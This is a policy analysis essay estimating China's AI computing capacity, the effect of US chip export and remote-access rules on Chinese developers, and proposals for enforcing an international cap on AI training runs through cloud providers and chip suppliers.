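The figures for legal purchases and Chinese chips come mostly from sales data. Those for smuggled and rented chips had to be estimated by simulating many combinations of guesses, so their ranges are wide.

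Nick Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million in the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, starting from how Chinese companies use their chips. He estimated that serving users keeps 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. If chips used for serving are busy 55 percent of the time, China needs about 431,000 H100-equivalents for serving, plus 128,000 for training. He divided the sum by 20 percent, his guess for the share of all Chinese chips working at a given moment. A guess of 10 percent would have given 5.6 million, and 30 percent, 1.9 million.

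The match between the two results is weak confirmation, partly because of that guess and partly because Corvino seems to have counted idle time twice. The 431,000 already includes idle chips. His own figures imply an average of about 271,000 busy chips, and dividing that by 20 percent gives 1.4 million.

Chinese officials reported computing capacity of 788 × 10¹⁸ operations a second for June 2025 (Tao 2025, *China's AI compute centers*). That equals about 800,000 H100 chips running 16-bit arithmetic. ChinaTalk estimates that there are 1.8 million chips inside China, but its figure is for a later date and includes smuggled chips, which official statistics may leave out.

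Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch scaled up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, assuming that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light, and combined the result with a second estimate, the number of gray-market sellers in China multiplied by their likely sales. Epoch's total is higher than ChinaTalk's largely because Epoch assumed that smugglers moved more of the newest chips.

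All these figures are small compared with American capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone has almost 4 million H100-equivalents in chips of its own design. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) projects that Chinese companies will own less than 5 percent as much computing power as the United States has in 2026, a figure that excludes rented chips.

Rented capacity is the most uncertain figure and the one the November 2026 rule affects most. King estimates between 670,000 H100-equivalents, based on reported deals, and 9 million, which is everything she thinks was available to rent worldwide. She considers the low end more likely. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated about 1.2 million. That was about a fifth of China's total capacity, but a third of what Chinese developers could use to train the most advanced models,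 because rented chips tend to be newer and sit in larger clusters.

The delay in sending data over long distances probably doesn't stop Chinese developers from training large models on rented chips, although ChinaTalk thought in April that it might. During training, chips exchange results mainly with other chips in the same building, so it matters little that the developer is in Beijing.

ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have nearly doubled China's rented and overseas capacity. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. This is better evidence of a constraint than any estimate of that capacity, because it shows that large companies tried to buy chips and failed.

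### What the chips cost

Epoch reports that smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one alleged case, a trader sold about 2,000 chips worth $50 million for $103 million. In another, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a premium of only 28 percent. Buyers also get no repairs or support from Nvidia.

Chinese hardware is also more expensive. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system costs about $8 million and performs nearly twice as many operations per second as a $2.6 million Nvidia system. For the same computing power, the Huawei system costs about 1.5 times as much and uses about twice as much electricity. Cheaper construction offsets some of this. Excluding hardware, a 400-megawatt data center costs about $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States.

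Rental prices, however, are hard to reconcile with a general shortage. TweakTown's *China has 'renting services' for NVIDIA AI GPUs, cheaper than the US*, citing the Financial Times, reports that small Chinese cloud companies rented out servers with eight A100s for about $6 an hour, compared with $10 in the United States. But the A100 dates from 2020, and a small provider with a few servers cannot supply a developer that needs thousands of new chips linked together. Chinese customers also hold contracts of five to seven years for much of the capacity in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), so the largest developers may not pay current rental prices.

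If the price of computing power rises by half, a developer with a fixed budget can buy a third less of it, unless a state backer makes up the difference.

### What happens to a run that loses half its chips

The training run in the earlier example took 146 days on 10,000 H100s and 293 days on 5,000. The developer can avoid this delay by halving the number of operations, which it can do in two main ways.

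It can train a smaller model. A common approximation for language models is

total operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × number of training tokens

If the developer cuts both the parameters and the training text by 29 percent, their product falls by about half, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The run takes 146 days again, but the model will probably be weaker. An outside observer would see the model released on schedule and might conclude that the restrictions had no effect.

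Developers can instead use more efficient training methods. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which do about as many operations a second as H100s. The same run would take about 153 days on 757 H100s, the most that a foreign data center may provide to restricted customers without a license. Corvino suspects that Chinese laboratories understate their computing and would multiply the reported chip-hours by 1.5, which gives about 230 days. Even then, a developer could stay below the licensing threshold and repeat, in under eight months, a run that alarmed American investors in January 2025.

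Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily help a restricted developer catch up with its competitors, however. DeepSeek published its methods, so an American laboratory with ten times as many chips can use them too. A restricted developer gains on its competitors only if it finds better methods than they do or keeps its own secret.

How long a shortage sets a country back also depends on how fast its capacity is growing:

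delay in years = log(1 / share of capacity kept) / log(yearly growth factor)

If China lost all its rented chips, it would keep about two-thirds of the capacity it can use for advanced training. The loss would set China back about seven months if that capacity doubles every year, or a little over four months if it triples.

ChinaTalk's more detailed model gives a similar result. Each 10 percentage points of rented capacity that the November rule stops would delay the growth of China's advanced computing power by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the headline would therefore correspond to stopping roughly half of that capacity. The actual share depends on how many licenses BIS grants, how many customers hide behind intermediaries and how BIS applies the exemption for recommendation systems. The exemption could matter a great deal because one customer, probably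 ByteDance, provides 69 percent of the revenue of the company that runs the two largest rental sites in Johor. ChinaTalk modeled only computing power and cautions that the delay in what AI models can do is probably shorter.

### Training, experiments and serving users

Developers first noticed the shortage when serving users. In the summer of 2025, Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections at Chinese companies. A few days after releasing Kimi K2, Moonshot acknowledged in a post that the model was very slow. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model because it feared the same problem. Moonshot paused new customers after releasing K3 a year later, which is consistent with the same shortage.

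Developers have some reason to exaggerate complaints like these, which also make a product look popular to customers. Other developers have reason to deny a shortage. In July 2025 Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, told CNBC that the company had enough computing power for the time being and did not need to buy more chips, according to Ta Nea's *Η Κίνα λανσάρει νέο μοντέλο Al με χαμηλότερο κόστος από το DeepSeek* (2025). Zhipu had been on the Entity List for six months and was reportedly preparing to go public.

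A developer without enough chips to serve users loses revenue and usage data, but it can reduce the loss by publishing its models' weights. Companies such as Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing and running models, can then serve users on their own chips. Mint suggests that this is one reason Chinese developers publish so many of their models.

Corvino estimates that serving users takes more than three times as many chips as training. A developer cannot always move chips between the two uses, because they often need different kinds. Nvidia's H20 has only about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed, but it is still very good at serving users because its memory is fast. Losing rented Blackwell chips therefore hurts training more than serving, even if the total number of chips barely changes.

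The effect of sanctions on experiments is the hardest to observe. Developers rarely publish the ideas they tested and dropped, and nobody outside a company can count the ideas it never tested. If a laboratory cuts experiments to protect its main training run, it finds fewer improvements, but the effect appears only a model or two later, when nobody can say with confidence what caused it.

### How far Chinese models trail

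Since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months, and by seven on average, according to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmark tests. Every model at the top of the index during that time came from the United States.

This comparison measures the gap fairly well but is poor evidence of what the restrictions did. It begins after the United States restricted chip sales in October 2022, so it doesn't show how large the gap was before then. It also relies on release dates, and developers often have stronger unreleased models. A developer that distills an American model may do better on common tests than on unfamiliar work.

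Seven months may seem a short lag for a country with a fifth or less of America's computing power. One explanation from Epoch AI, which does not depend on distillation, is that once one laboratory shows something is possible, others are more willing to put effort into it and can reconstruct the method from public information, hired staff and gossip. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months of its release, despite having little public information. Several laboratories also followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own.

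A follower needs less computing power than a leader because it can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. Restrictions could therefore burden Chinese developers heavily without increasing their lag much. A steady lag also doesn't prove that the restrictions failed, because they may have kept Chinese developers from overtaking the leaders, which probably takes many more experiments than catching up.

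### The first reports after the November rule

Reuters published the first detailed account of delays on November 26, 2026, a week after the remote-access rule took effect. The report, carried by The Business Times, relies on anonymous sources familiar with Zhipu and Moonshot. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

Two people said that Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One of them attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation at American laboratories. The same person said that Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the chip rule could delay it further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

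The dates support this division. Data centers that already had Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license, so the rule can hardly explain why a model was already overdue in November. Some suppliers did pull back before the rule. In early November, Oracle canceled a reported lease of 100,000 chips after American officials expressed concern, but those chips were for Tencent, not Zhipu. The model's size may also be part of the explanation, because a much larger training run can go wrong for purely technical reasons. GLM-5.5 is to have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released that same week.

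The claim about Moonshot comes from one person with knowledge of its operations. This person said that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and that capacity in China could not make up the difference. The person estimated that Kimi K4 might not appear until around the middle of 2027.

That forecast implies a smaller slowdown than it seems to. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The six-month interval counts K2.5 as a major release. K3 came a year after K2, so a K4 in mid-2027 would keep the same pace between whole version numbers. In that case, the rule would only have prevented an intermediate model that Moonshot might otherwise have released in January 2027.

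If all six months of Moonshot's cycle depended on computing power, losing half of that power would double the cycle. But more chips do not speed up some of the work, such as designing the model and checking the results. If that work takes two months, the other four would have to become ten, which would mean losing 60 percent of the computing power. The estimate therefore assumes that Moonshot depends very heavily on chips abroad. This is plausible, because the source said the company rents its training capacity and gives priority to foreign providers. Moonshot is also looking for capacity in Europe, where operators with Chinese customers face the same threshold, and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

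In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the safeguards and the chip rule affect different stages of training. The safeguards mainly affect post-training, in which a developer refines a finished base model, often using answers from other models, so their effect comes soon and falls on intermediate releases. The chip rule affects pretraining, the long run that builds the base model, so its effect comes later and falls on flagships. If he is right, a late GLM-5.4 or K2.5 would suggest that the safeguards were working, and a late K4 would suggest that the chip rule was. GLM-5.5 is harder to classify because Zhipu was still training it when the rule took effect.

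### Whether restrictions speed up the alternatives

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, argues that tighter controls on chips and distillation could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028, and that without such controls Chinese developers will stay close to the frontier. Evidence from other sources also points to a real constraint on these developers. Chinese companies apply for chips they do not get, ration their services and rent chips abroad when they cannot buy them at home. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after visits to several Chinese AI companies, also concludes that the constraint is real. It cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as China's whole AI industry.

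Others think that the controls pushed China to develop what it could no longer buy. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* credits the chip ban with turning Chinese laboratories toward efficient designs, shared models and hardware from companies other than Nvidia. It mentions that DeepSeek spent less than $300,000 on the further training that turned V3 into its R1 reasoning model. That figure excludes the far larger cost of V3 itself. The House Select Committee, which wants stricter controls, agrees that the existing ones "shaped" Chinese models without stopping them, and that companies such as Moonshot prioritized lightweight designs. That description no longer fits Moonshot well, since its K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters.

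Efficient methods are worth money to every developer, including those with plenty of chips, so Chinese laboratories would have worked on them even without the controls. A shortage of chips gives a developer another reason to save computing power, but there is no good estimate of how much sooner the laboratories found these methods because of the controls.

The case for chips is stronger, because the controls remove a competitor. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, says that the November rule will slow innovation at Chinese AI companies and that Chinese chipmakers now have the whole domestic market. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a TrendForce projection that Chinese companies will supply half of China's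 AI chip market in 2026. However, their share can rise because foreign companies sell fewer chips, even if Chinese companies don't make any more.

In 2025 Epoch AI judged that Chinese chips were too few, too prone to defects and spread across too many developers to support the largest training runs. Huawei's output has grown since then, but Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Pak that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips.

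Both sides can be right about different years. Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind American ones in the near term, but also expects developers that have already adapted to domestic chips to get a head start and the industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at a level close to that of leading Western developers. Chan's proposed test is how well Chinese models perform when developers train them entirely on Chinese chips. Zhipu's image generator GLM-Image met that condition in January 2026, but it is less than 1 percent of the size planned for GLM-5.5.

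## Proposals to enforce an international limit on AI development through intermediaries

The United States designed its chip controls to keep Chinese developers behind American ones, so American companies may still train models of any size. Some researchers want a limit that applies to every developer, because they believe a sufficiently advanced model could cause a catastrophe no matter who trains it. Governments could enforce such a limit through the same chip sellers and cloud companies, but they would need different rules.

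A government that wants to stop every dangerous training run must first restrict its own firms, and it needs other governments to restrict theirs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

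Governments can act quickly on firms under their jurisdiction. In June 2026, according to Brookings, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

A limit on all developers would depend on what a developer does, wherever it is based. This suits compute providers, which can measure the size of a job much better than they can identify a customer's real owner. But nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so the main proposals use the number of operations as a rough proxy for danger.

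A developer that cancels a forbidden run would also need to get its computing power back quickly for permitted work. The Entity List would be a poor model because a firm can leave it only by a unanimous vote.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. In the version it sketches, a certified country would license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the firms that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data center operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms or for unlicensed projects, and they would have to report customers who train the most advanced models. An operator that broke these rules would face penalties and might lose its license.

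If a country refused to adopt the standards or failed to enforce them, members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from that country. They could also stop selling chips to it. The import ban would mainly affect deployers. A German carmaker, for example, would have to find out which model its software supplier had used. Taken literally, the ban might cover a large share of world trade, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. The ban on chip sales would be much easier to enforce.

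Members could also make enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept trading freely with an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate, much as a foreign bank risks a secondary sanction. In most agreements, each member hopes that others will take on the burden of punishing violators. With this condition, members could avoid punishing a violator only by agreeing to change the rules. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few large markets left, others might stop enforcing the rules too.

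The idea has precedents in transport: the United States can bar airlines from countries that do not meet international safety standards, and ports can turn away ships from countries that neglect maritime rules. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties had mostly failed to achieve their intended effects, but treaties with enforcement provisions tied to trade and finance were the most likely to succeed.

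### Draft agreements to halt or cap training

Other proposals would forbid the largest training runs instead of licensing them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a moratorium using principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a more detailed agreement to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

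The draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, would have been illegal. Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into registered data centers that inspectors can enter. At 40 percent utilization, 16 H100s would need five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. BIS's limit for restricted customers in November 2026 was about 47 times as high as the 16-H100 threshold.

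Under the proposed agreement, each member government would have to stop any forbidden training run by a cloud company in its country. In a post on countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI explains that people and companies from member countries could not fund, host or equip banned research anywhere in the world. Nonmembers would get no advanced chips, and they could not use members' chips remotely for such research. Members would also ban imports of nonmembers' AI services. If any country still moved toward superintelligence, members would start with sanctions, then turn to cyber operations, and finally seize or disable its hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its large chip clusters.

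The draft is less strict with the United States and China, its two most powerful members. An inspector could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council approved the inspection by consensus. The council would initially consist of those two countries, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Both could still gather information through their intelligence services, on which the draft relies heavily.

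*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) doubts that such an agreement would need strong enforcement. If leaders understood that a race to superintelligence was likely to end in war or disaster for everyone, the danger might deter them from cheating. It would not deter governments or companies that think the danger is exaggerated, and they are the most likely to refuse to take part.

The AI safety organizations Conjecture and ControlAI have proposed an agreement to limit AI development that middle powers, meaning countries weaker than the United States and China, could begin without either of them. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and population. Members would jointly impose penalties for developing dangerous AI outside the agreement, rising from export controls to targeted sanctions, embargoes and full economic isolation.

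Leicht objects in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that the US government would never let another country dictate its AI policy. The United States could also threaten the coalition's members one at a time. The coalition might still have some leverage, because American chip designers depend on Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory. If the Netherlands and South Korea withheld them, they could slow American developers more than most other countries could. But they would lose a lot of business, and they rely on the United States for their defense.

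### What the record of banking oversight suggests

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, presses governments to supervise their banks. Experts from other countries review a government's laws and, as Trager and colleagues explain, use 11 outcomes to judge whether those laws work. The FATF puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey" or "black" list. The FATF cannot fine banks, but foreign banks examine payments from listed countries more closely or refuse them.

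In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing by the FATF reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to make financing terrorism a crime. The FATF tells countries what they must do to get off the list. Pakistan left the grey list in 2022, after spending four years on it and completing 34 agreed steps.

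The FATF has been better at getting countries to change their laws than at making those laws effective. By its own count in 2022, 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36 percent ten years earlier, but many still struggled to show results. North Korea has continued to build nuclear weapons even though the FATF has called for countermeasures against it since 2011. The FATF also decides by consensus, which makes powerful countries hard to list. In 2023 it suspended Russia's membership but did not blacklist it.

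For some United Nations sanctions, the Security Council appoints a panel of experts to trace violations, and a committee of all 15 Council members decides by consensus which people and companies to list. A panel can name a bank or shipping company that helped a sanctioned party, but only member states can punish that company. In March 2024, Russia vetoed an extension of the North Korea panel, which had been investigating reported arms deals between the two countries, and the panel closed.

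The FATF also has an advantage that an AI organization would lack, because most governments give up little by supervising their banks better. Malaysia might agree to similar checks on its data centers to protect its chip supply. But a country with leading developers would have to give up models it wants for its economy or army, so a bad review is much less likely to persuade it.

### A cloud customer, a data center owner and a government

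Intermediaries' ability to enforce a limit depends on who controls the chips. Suppose three developers each have 10,000 H100s and plan the run described earlier, which uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations, 50 times the limit in the MIRI draft. One is a private company that rents its chips from a large cloud provider, another is a private company with its own data center, and the third is a government.

The cloud customer is the easiest to stop, because the provider can close its account. But at 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s pass 10²² operations in 42 minutes and 10²⁴ in about three days, so the provider needs to know about the run before it starts. Both the licensing scheme and the MIRI draft require developers to report large runs in advance. Closing the account late is much less useful because, as *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out, nobody can yet prove to other countries that every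 copy of a trained model is gone.

A company with its own data center has no outside provider that could refuse to serve it. If the company is in a member country, the government can order it to stop, inspect the building and have its electricity cut off. This may work very well, but it regulates the developer directly rather than through intermediaries. If the company is in a country outside the agreement, members can act only on its suppliers and foreign customers, so its existing chips can keep running.

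MIRI expects the stock of chips outside the agreement to shrink as they break down and become obsolete, but better training methods could outweigh that loss. Suppose that each year a tenth of the chips fail and the operations needed for a given result fall to a third of the previous year's number, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite. A training run that takes 146 days now would take 54 days after one year and 20 after two. MIRI argues that a country short of computing power would need many years to make up for the shortage through its own research. That is plausible only if the rest of the world stops publishing better methods.

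A government running its own AI project controls the data center, the power supply and the police. It can classify the site and cover its suppliers' losses. Barnett warns that governments might stockpile chips before a limit takes effect and refuse to let inspectors into military sites. Trager and colleagues leave military and intelligence projects out of their scheme because they expect an agreement on them to take longer. Foreign chipmakers can still limit how large a government project grows. Beyond that, other countries have to put pressure on the government itself or attack the project. The government might also accept inspections in exchange for the right to inspect its rivals, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons.

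Sanctions therefore have the most leverage over a training run on a rented cloud, less over one in a private data center, and the least over a government project, because the people able to stop the run have progressively less to gain by stopping it. A large cloud provider wants to protect its other business. The managers of a private data center want the model, although they may fear fines or prison. Officials in charge of a state project may be promoted for finishing it.

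Barnett recommends selling fewer chips to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, so that more developers rely on a provider that can stop them. Strict rules that apply only to cloud companies would drive developers away from the cloud.

### Commercial advantage, hidden projects and better methods

A safety limit could also become a way to hold back competitors. Tan reports that supporters of American cloud controls already argue that the controls would help protect American developers' commercial lead. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Each country would have some protection against the other because it could refuse approval in return. A French company would have no such protection if either country rejected its run to help an American or Chinese competitor.

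A limit set at a fixed number of operations leaves less room for favoritism than judging danger case by case. But it favors companies that train large models before it takes effect, because the draft lets people keep using existing models. Inspections could also expose trade secrets. Trager and colleagues would mostly have governments inspect their own firms, which protects secrets but relies on governments that may want those firms to succeed.

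The limit might also drive dangerous work into hiding. A developer that no cloud company will serve could move to a country outside the agreement or offer its staff to a government that wants the model. Scher and colleagues answer that large projects are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity. The people essential to building leading models also probably number in the hundreds, so other countries might notice if many of them disappeared. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers. These measures would probably expose a secret data center with 10,000 chips but would be much less likely to find one with 16.

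Small data centers matter more as training methods improve. If the operations needed for a given result keep falling by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today will take 10²² in a little over four years. Barnett cites estimates of the reduction as high as sixtyfold a year, which would shorten this to less than 14 months. A developer could then train the model on 16 H100s in 18 days, without a cloud company or anyone's approval. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that better algorithms are likely to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run, even under a verified agreement.

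Scher and colleagues would respond by lowering the thresholds and banning research that makes training more efficient. Cloud companies could do little to enforce that ban, because researchers can develop more efficient methods with few or no chips. The draft relies instead on interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside organizations that might be doing banned research.
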